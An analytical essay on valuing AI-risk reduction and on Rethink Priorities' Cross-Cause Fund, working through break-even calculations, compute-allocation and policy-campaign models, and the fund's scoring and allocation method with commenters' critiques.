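If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a basis point of risk reduction is worth about $340 billion to the US government. The government should refuse to pay $1 trillion for a basis point but accept any of the prices that people suggested to Linch Zhang, which ranged from $25 million to $20 billion. Jones's formula makes the first billion dollars barely more effective per dollar than the next trillion. In practice, though, a government could start with the most cost-effective projects, so a few billion dollars may be easy to justify even if 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, isn't.

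In the formula, more spending always lowers the risk, so it can't represent spending that makes the risk worse. The commenter was very worried about the effects of spending $100 billion a year, since many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger.

### Break-even analysis

Someone who distrusts every estimate of ξ can instead calculate how effective a program would have to be to justify its cost. In October 2025, RAND, a US policy research organisation, published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their costs. It published *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* in March 2026. *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a Society Speaks page where the public can vote on claims about such an investment,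 describes the March study as a break-even analysis across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a program costs $100 billion, and AI-related fraud, cyberattacks and accidents would otherwise cost the country $2 trillion. The program pays for itself if it prevents 5% of that harm. If all American lives are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a 1% chance of extinction adds an expected loss of $34 trillion, and the program needs to prevent only 0.3% of the combined harm. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, the requirement rises to 4.3%, close to the 5% needed with no extinction risk.

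The analyst does not have to guess what the program will achieve, and readers can judge whether 0.3% or 5% is believable. But the calculation does not help them judge, because a low threshold is not evidence that a program will meet it. The same was true of the break-even against GiveWell's bar.

Break-even analysis can't show how much to spend, either. If the $100 billion program prevents 1% of the combined harm, it returns $360 billion, but the first $50 billion might have produced nearly all of that return. Choosing the right size requires knowing how much harm each extra dollar prevents, which again takes something like ξ.

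### Extinction against unlimited growth

Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider whether a benevolent planner would refuse to build AI that can do all human work. In their best scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. In the bad scenarios, AI with different goals takes control. Humans may then go extinct immediately, or later through a random event or after the AI gains a new capability.

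Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay large amounts to prevent extinction even if it is unlikely. If no amount of money can bring the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the AI. The only assumption they find that overturns this result is that well-being can rise without limit as people get richer.

Jones's inputs can show why that assumption matters. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left is worth about 4.5 times annual consumption for each year. In his utility function, the well-being of one year is then

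$$5.5 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where *c* is consumption relative to today's. This equals 4.5 today and can never exceed 5.5. For unlimited wealth over the same 40 years, a person would accept at most an 18% chance of immediate death, because 4.5 is 82% of 5.5. If well-being is instead 4.5 + ln *c*, it has no upper limit. A thousandfold rise in consumption would bring it to 11.4, and the person would accept a 61% chance of death. Even without a limit, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk.

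They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety, and note that they left out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk. However, willingness to pay is only a maximum price, so spending is too low only if someone can reduce the risk for less.

### When compute is scarcer than money

Extra money may not buy much safety research if the work needs frontier AI systems and the labs have already committed all their chips. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a lab should divide its computing power. In the reference case, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months.

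More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose services now, but capabilities advance on the same schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But people also live with each dangerous level for longer, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will eventually free up.

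Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research by the customer services lost under each. The result depends on the share of compute customers can use once the research is finished. If that share is above 63.5%, delaying the research loses more services than taking compute from customers. If it is lower, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if research already uses more than 64% of compute. In one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking compute from research.

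In the main example, a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Using the compute that would have run those services for safety work instead, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early work is worth more because safety knowledge reduces the danger in every later month. Cutting capability research as well would lower the chance by less than another percentage point.

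If the lab's customers pay $60 billion a year and the services are worth that much, two months of services cost about $10 billion. That reduces the risk by 1,100 to 2,400 basis points, at $4 million to $10 million per basis point. The price in Jones's baseline is more than 100,000 times higher. Neither price is based on observed results of safety work. Gan describes the probabilities as a scenario built from risk judgements, and calibrates the model to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research.

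### The value of a policy campaign

Donors can't move a lab's compute themselves, but they can campaign for a law that requires the lab to do it. A basic model of such a campaign is

$$\text{risk removed per dollar} = \frac{\Delta P \times E}{C}$$

where Δ*P* is the increase in the law's chance of passing, *E* the effect of the law on risk and *C* the cost of the campaign.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $5 million campaign raises a law's chance of passing from 10% to 12%. The law would remove 5 basis points of risk if companies complied, and there is an even chance that they would. The expected reduction is 0.02 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.05 basis points, which is 10 basis points per $1 billion. That is below the 17 that Denkenberger and colleagues estimate for AI safety and well above the 0.75 needed to match GiveWell's bar.

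Δ*P* is easy to overestimate. If ten groups campaign together and each claims the full two percentage points, their combined estimate is ten times too high. *E* can also be too high. If the law would have passed three years later anyway, the campaign deserves credit only for the risk that the law removes in those three years.

The donor counts the $5 million, but a government should also count what companies spend to comply. If compliance costs $20 billion and the law removes an expected 2.5 basis points of risk once it passes, the price is $8 billion per basis point. That is a bargain for a government that values a basis point at $340 billion, but Sempere would quickly reject an existential-risk project that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point.

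A large enough *E* can make almost any campaign look worthwhile. If a law would produce Gan's fall from 75% to 51%, a campaign that raises the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000 is worth 0.24 basis points, nearly five times as much as the campaign in the example. Nobody can distinguish a change that small from no change.

Campaigns can also try to increase public spending. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. If a $5 million campaign adds two percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion research program, it raises expected spending by $20 million. If removing one basis point of risk costs $60 million, the campaign removes a third of a basis point, or 67 basis points per $1 billion donated. At the price in Jones's baseline, it removes only 0.003 basis points per $1 billion.

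Jones told Gilson that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do. If foreign labs race ahead when one country restricts its own, *E* is smaller for a national law than it first appears. Jones also imagines international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons, which would reduce this problem but are probably harder to achieve. If foreign competition would halve the effect of a national law, a campaign for a treaty is better than an equally expensive campaign for the law only if it raises the treaty's chances by more than half as much as the other campaign would raise the law's.

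## The Cross-Cause Fund: a model that allocates donations

Many donors find several of the views in the last few sections partly convincing but must still decide where to give. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched its Cross-Cause Fund for these donors on 20 May. The fund pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, using a model that scores each one under 14 moral and empirical outlooks. People can also run a version of the model on their own answers to the Donor Compass, an online quiz with four main questions and an advanced mode.

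The launch post, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, lists the eight funds. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund) and three on animal welfare (the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two run by the Navigation Fund). The other three cover catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio for biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page, the AI fund pays for research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy. It raised $20 million and disbursed $11.1 million between December 2024 and September 2025.

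### From simulations to a score

Rethink Priorities first simulates what extra money achieves at each fund, in units that suit the fund's work, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. It runs thousands to millions of simulations per fund, according to its *Methodology*. The results for each kind of benefit go into a separate grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything after year 500.

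Each risk profile is a way of reducing a spread of outcomes to one number. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes the main ones:

- The neutral profile takes the expected value.
- The upside-sceptical profile counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.
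- The downside-critical profile multiplies every harm by five.
- A combined profile does both.

The others use weighted linear utility, one of the rules in Duffy's work on risk aversion, at different strengths.

A worldview then turns the grids into one score per fund. In the launch version, each worldview chose a risk profile, a moral weight *m* for each kind of benefit, a factor *d* between 0 and 1 for each period, and a discount *a* for the chance of an AI catastrophe. If *v* is the number in the grid for that risk profile, the score is

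$$(1-a)\sum_{b} m_b \sum_{t} v_{b,t}\, d_t$$

where *b* runs over the benefits and *t* over the periods. For the AI fund, *a* is zero.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with data from March 2026, shortly before the launch. The example uses a worldview that is risk-neutral and gives weight only to humans. A year of life counts as 1, a year of disability averted as 0.8 and a one-year doubling of someone's income as 0.3. Benefits are also weighted by when they occur, with the weight falling from 1 in the first five years to 0.1 after year 500. For every $1 million, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period and 910, 325 and 65 in the next three, or about 12,900 after weighting. Adding the health and income benefits gives a total score of about 20,000. That is 20 per $1,000, close to the 21 DALYs per $1,000 that the 2023 model used for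 GiveWell's bar.

### The AI fund's scores

Here are the scores for the five funds that help humans. The two columns differ only in the risk profile.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

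Nearly all of the AI fund's neutral score comes from the period after year 500. Undoing the factor of 0.1 gives about 1.1 × 10^31 years of life per $1 million, which is the product of the cut in extinction risk and the value of survival. Neither can be calculated from the score alone. If the fund removes a net one basis point per $1 billion, survival must be worth about 10^38 years of life. If it removes the 17 basis points that Denkenberger and colleagues estimated for AI safety, survival is worth about 6 × 10^36. Rethink Priorities lists the size of the cut among its uncertain assumptions and describes such inputs as best guesses made after consulting experts in its network.

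Harm enters the model as simulated outcomes below zero, and for the AI fund it is almost as large as the benefit. The sceptical profile removes most of the value of the best 2.5% of outcomes, which lowers the score from slightly positive to very negative. The two scores imply that the removed part is worth about 2.8 × 10^31 and everything else about −2.7 × 10^31. The neutral score is the small difference between them, so if the harms were about 4% larger, the AI fund would do more harm than good on average. A difference this small is also hard to estimate by simulation when most of the value lies in rare outcomes, as the 2023 model showed. Under the downside-critical profile, the same figures imply a score of about −10^32 or lower.

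Rethink Priorities interprets the negative scores as meaning that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. But the profile can produce a negative score even when the most likely outcome is no effect, because it discounts rare successes and counts rare harms in full. In the simplified version of the 2023 megaproject, success had a 1.9% chance, so all of it falls in the top 2.5% of outcomes. The profile would remove 97% of the weight on success and none of the weight on backfire, changing the expected effect from +0.0165 to about −0.002. Someone who distrusts extreme claims in general might also want to discount the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

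### Combining the worldviews

Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, or degree of belief. It then needs a rule for turning 14 sets of scores into one allocation. Philosophers don't agree on such a rule, so the launch version used nine and averaged the resulting allocations, again weighted by credence. The current version uses six.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose a donor has 80% credence in the sceptical column above and 20% in the neutral one, and $10 million to give:

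- If each worldview spends a share of the money equal to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.
- If the donor averages the scores and funds the highest, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million. A fifth of 10^31 is still vastly more than GiveWell's 20,000.

Under the second rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, the AI fund's average score is positive only if the donor's credence in the neutral view is above 96%. For Sentinel Bio, a little over 4% is enough.

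Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews like delegates negotiating a split of the budget. Nash bargaining, for example, picks the split that maximises the product of each side's gains over having no deal. Multiplying all of a worldview's scores by a trillion doesn't increase its share, so the method limits the influence of the far future without setting its value to zero.

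### From scores to a split

The model allocates the budget in $2 million steps. After each step, it lowers the score of the fund that received the money, following a curve that Rethink Priorities based on its own assessments and those of fund managers and outside experts. In the walkthrough, which uses $10 million steps, the first $10 million under the neutral worldview goes to Sentinel Bio. Of a $100 million budget, $60 million goes to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. The AI fund receives nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples.

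The fund's actual split assumes a budget of $200 million. According to commenters, animal welfare received 46% at launch, including 13 percentage points for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. One commenter objected that animals got 2.5 times as much as humans, and that AI risk got about a third of the money. That ratio puts global health at about 18% and leaves 36% for catastrophic risks, so the third attributed to AI risk probably also includes biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

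Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution gave out more than $700,000 according to the split recommended at the time. The last column shows how $700,000 would be divided using the launch shares.

| Recipients | Share at launch | Amount from $700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 13% | $91,000 |
| The Navigation Fund's two animal funds | 33% | $231,000 |
| Three catastrophic risk funds | about 36% | about $250,000 |
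| Two global health funds | about 18% | about $130,000 |

The whole distribution was smaller than one of the model's $2 million steps. Rethink Priorities justifies using the larger budget by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor" whose total giving is large enough for returns to diminish. This makes sense if the pool grows, or if other donors will fund the best opportunities anyway. If the pool stays at a few million dollars and no one else funds those opportunities, some of the money goes to funds that deserve it only after others have received tens of millions.

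For some funds, by contrast, the recommended amount is several times their current budget, so Rethink Priorities may hold part of the money back. For example, a tenth of $200 million would equal everything Longview's AI fund raised in its first nine months.

### The discount for an AI catastrophe

If AI kills everyone in ten years, a child saved from malaria today gets ten more years of life instead of sixty. The launch version accounted for this with the discount *a*. It cut the scores of every fund except the AI one by 40% under a worldview with a 40% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe.

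Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, used a 40% discount for the launch. He had asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He called the result an approximation that wasn't based on a rigorous model, and hoped to replace it with an estimate from a formal survey or expert panel. The discount also had to cover futures in which AI kills no one but transforms the world and makes today's charity work pointless.

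A reader doubted that 46% for animal welfare could be right given how fast AI was advancing. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would give the AI fund little more and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. The March scores help explain why. A 90% discount lowers Sentinel Bio's neutral score to 1.12 × 10^30, still slightly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30. Under the sceptical profile, the AI fund's score is negative whatever the discount on the other funds.

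A single percentage is also crude, since a catastrophe in year 30 wouldn't erase benefits that arrive in year 2. The time grid can't easily fix this, because it seems to count years of life when a fund saves someone rather than when that person lives them. About 97% of the life-years from GiveWell's fund fall in the first ten years, although a young child would live most of their years after that.

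Rethink Priorities has since replaced the discount with a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier can be above 1, for instance if AI makes it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. The multipliers leave out extinction, which the model now handles separately.

### Any weight on the far future

One reader asked whether the model would be very sensitive to whether the period after year 500 gets a zero or nonzero weight. Rethink Priorities agreed that it can be. With the March data, the AI fund matches GiveWell's neutral score once that period gets a weight of about 2 × 10^-27. Nobody could justify choosing that weight over one ten times larger or smaller, so in practice the factor is a choice between counting the period and ignoring it.

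Rethink Priorities answered that it doesn't have to choose one setting for the switch. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Risk attitudes also matter, since a cautious worldview that counts the far future favors avoiding a fund that might damage that future. This answer works for aggregation rules that give each worldview its own share, but it does little for a rule that averages raw scores, because a value of 10^31 dominates the average even when some worldviews ignore the far future.

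Vasco Grilo, who had also examined the 2023 defaults, pointed out that Rethink Priorities leaves out the effects of farm reforms on soil ants and termites because they are too uncertain, yet includes effects after year 500. Rethink Priorities replied that researchers already have frameworks for valuing extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad. Nick Laing, another commenter, would rather leave out both.

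People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how bad it is, though, and the AI fund scores so highly because the model assumes a time of perils. In the earlier comparison, a project that removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion was worth 21 times as much as nets if risk stays at 20% in every century. With a time of perils, the AI fund's neutral score is more than 10^25 times GiveWell's. Rethink Priorities said it adopted this assumption partly because it is common among people who work on these risks and partly because it makes the calculation tractable. It called the lack of other risk paths a weakness and is considering a discount that grows with distance in time, in line with Bernard's work.

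### Close calls and average data

Rethink Priorities warns on the *Cross-Cause Fund* home page that it has less confidence in the division among the three catastrophic risk funds than in the rest of the allocation, because that division depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each source. The March scores for Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund differ by only 1%, so shifting a little of the assumed risk from pandemics to nuclear war would reverse their order.

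For some funds the data describe average results when the model needs marginal ones. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* post about the first distribution, Grilo asked about the cage-free campaigns of The Humane League, an animal charity. Laura Duffy explained the estimate:

1. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews such groups, put the campaigns' results at between 2 and 44 hens per dollar. As a lognormal distribution, that has a mean of 14.
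2. The charity itself reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy's team multiplied this by 6 to 15, because the campaigns had also brought reforms forward, and then cut the result by 70% because money given in 2026 probably achieves less than past money did.
3. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Grilo pointed out that the first estimate is also an average and should be discounted somewhat. Cutting it by 30%, for example, would lower the combined figure from 10 to about 8. Duffy agreed that marginal figures are what matter and said she had found only averages for the first version. She also thought other factors mattered more to the allocation. That seems right, because a different risk profile can turn the AI fund's score from positive to negative.

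Several AI organisations often try to influence the same governments, and one clumsy campaign can spoil the others' chances. Rethink Priorities names this as a concern mainly for AI funders, but its model doesn't include it. The model also doesn't distinguish between extra money being less likely to succeed and being more likely to backfire, although a cautious donor would care about the difference.

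### Who chose the inputs

Laing's main concern was the people behind the model. He had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank the past work and interests of the research team listed on Rethink Priorities' website, and found a strong tilt towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. By his count, half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He thought a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needed a more balanced team, though he didn't question the quality of the work.

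Davis replied that Laing had the wrong list. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity and managed an animal welfare fund. He said that some people working on catastrophic risk thought the team too friendly to animals, while some in animal welfare and some in global health each thought it favoured the other two causes over their own. Because the model's inputs are public, he asked critics to name specific ones they thought were wrong.

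Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together account for five of the eight funds it recommends. It discloses this, and says that it plays no role in these funders' grant decisions and that nobody outside Rethink Priorities helped choose the funds.

Davis also argued that staff would struggle to bias the result even if they wanted to, because they often can't predict how an input will change it. But this also makes errors hard for outsiders to find, and Laing would have trouble identifying the wrong input without knowing which ones matter. At launch, Rethink Priorities promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would help, but it still asks readers in its FAQ to check back soon.

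Other readers disputed particular choices. The launch inputs put 60% credence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and one reader's credence was far lower. That reader preferred W. D. Ross's account of competing duties, which wasn't among the 14 worldviews. Rethink Priorities suggested trying to represent Ross's theory in the advanced mode. It concedes that its versions of duty-based theories are only stand-ins, because the model has to give every option a single number, which such theories don't do.

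Grilo objected to the quiz's options for animals. The lowest nonzero option sets a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's, but someone who weights animals by neuron count would use about a millionth. If the donor also gives chickens and fish very little weight, more of the money goes to the human-focused funds. Rethink Priorities again pointed to the advanced mode, which another reader had found to be little more than a spreadsheet of unexplained terms.

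### What has changed since 2023

Rethink Priorities declined to endorse the 2023 model's defaults because its staff couldn't agree on them. The new model assigns credences to the competing views, so the organisation can endorse one allocation without settling the disagreements. It also adds diminishing returns and counts the future more than 500 years from now without an end date, whereas the 2023 model stopped at the year 3023 by default.

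Rethink Priorities has revised the model since the launch. Each worldview now has two factors for every period, one for the chance that effects fade and one for the chance that nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. The model also now separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does, so under a risk-averse worldview, helping chickens can count as a gamble that might achieve nothing.

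Most inputs outside the fund estimates are still single numbers, although Rethink Priorities plans to add distributions. The organization considers beliefs about animals, risk and the far future at least as important to the allocation as the cost-effectiveness data. It chose its own values for these beliefs, the credences and the 97.5th percentile cutoff after research and consultation. It says a different cutoff would have produced different results.

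Rethink Priorities defends the expense of modelling by claiming that a 0.001% improvement could justify a million-dollar investment for someone allocating hundreds of millions of dollars. But 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. To repay $1 million, the model would have to make the $200 million 0.5% more effective, which is still a small improvement when the alternatives can differ by factors of ten or more. If it were used only for the first distribution of $700,000, it would have to more than double the good done.
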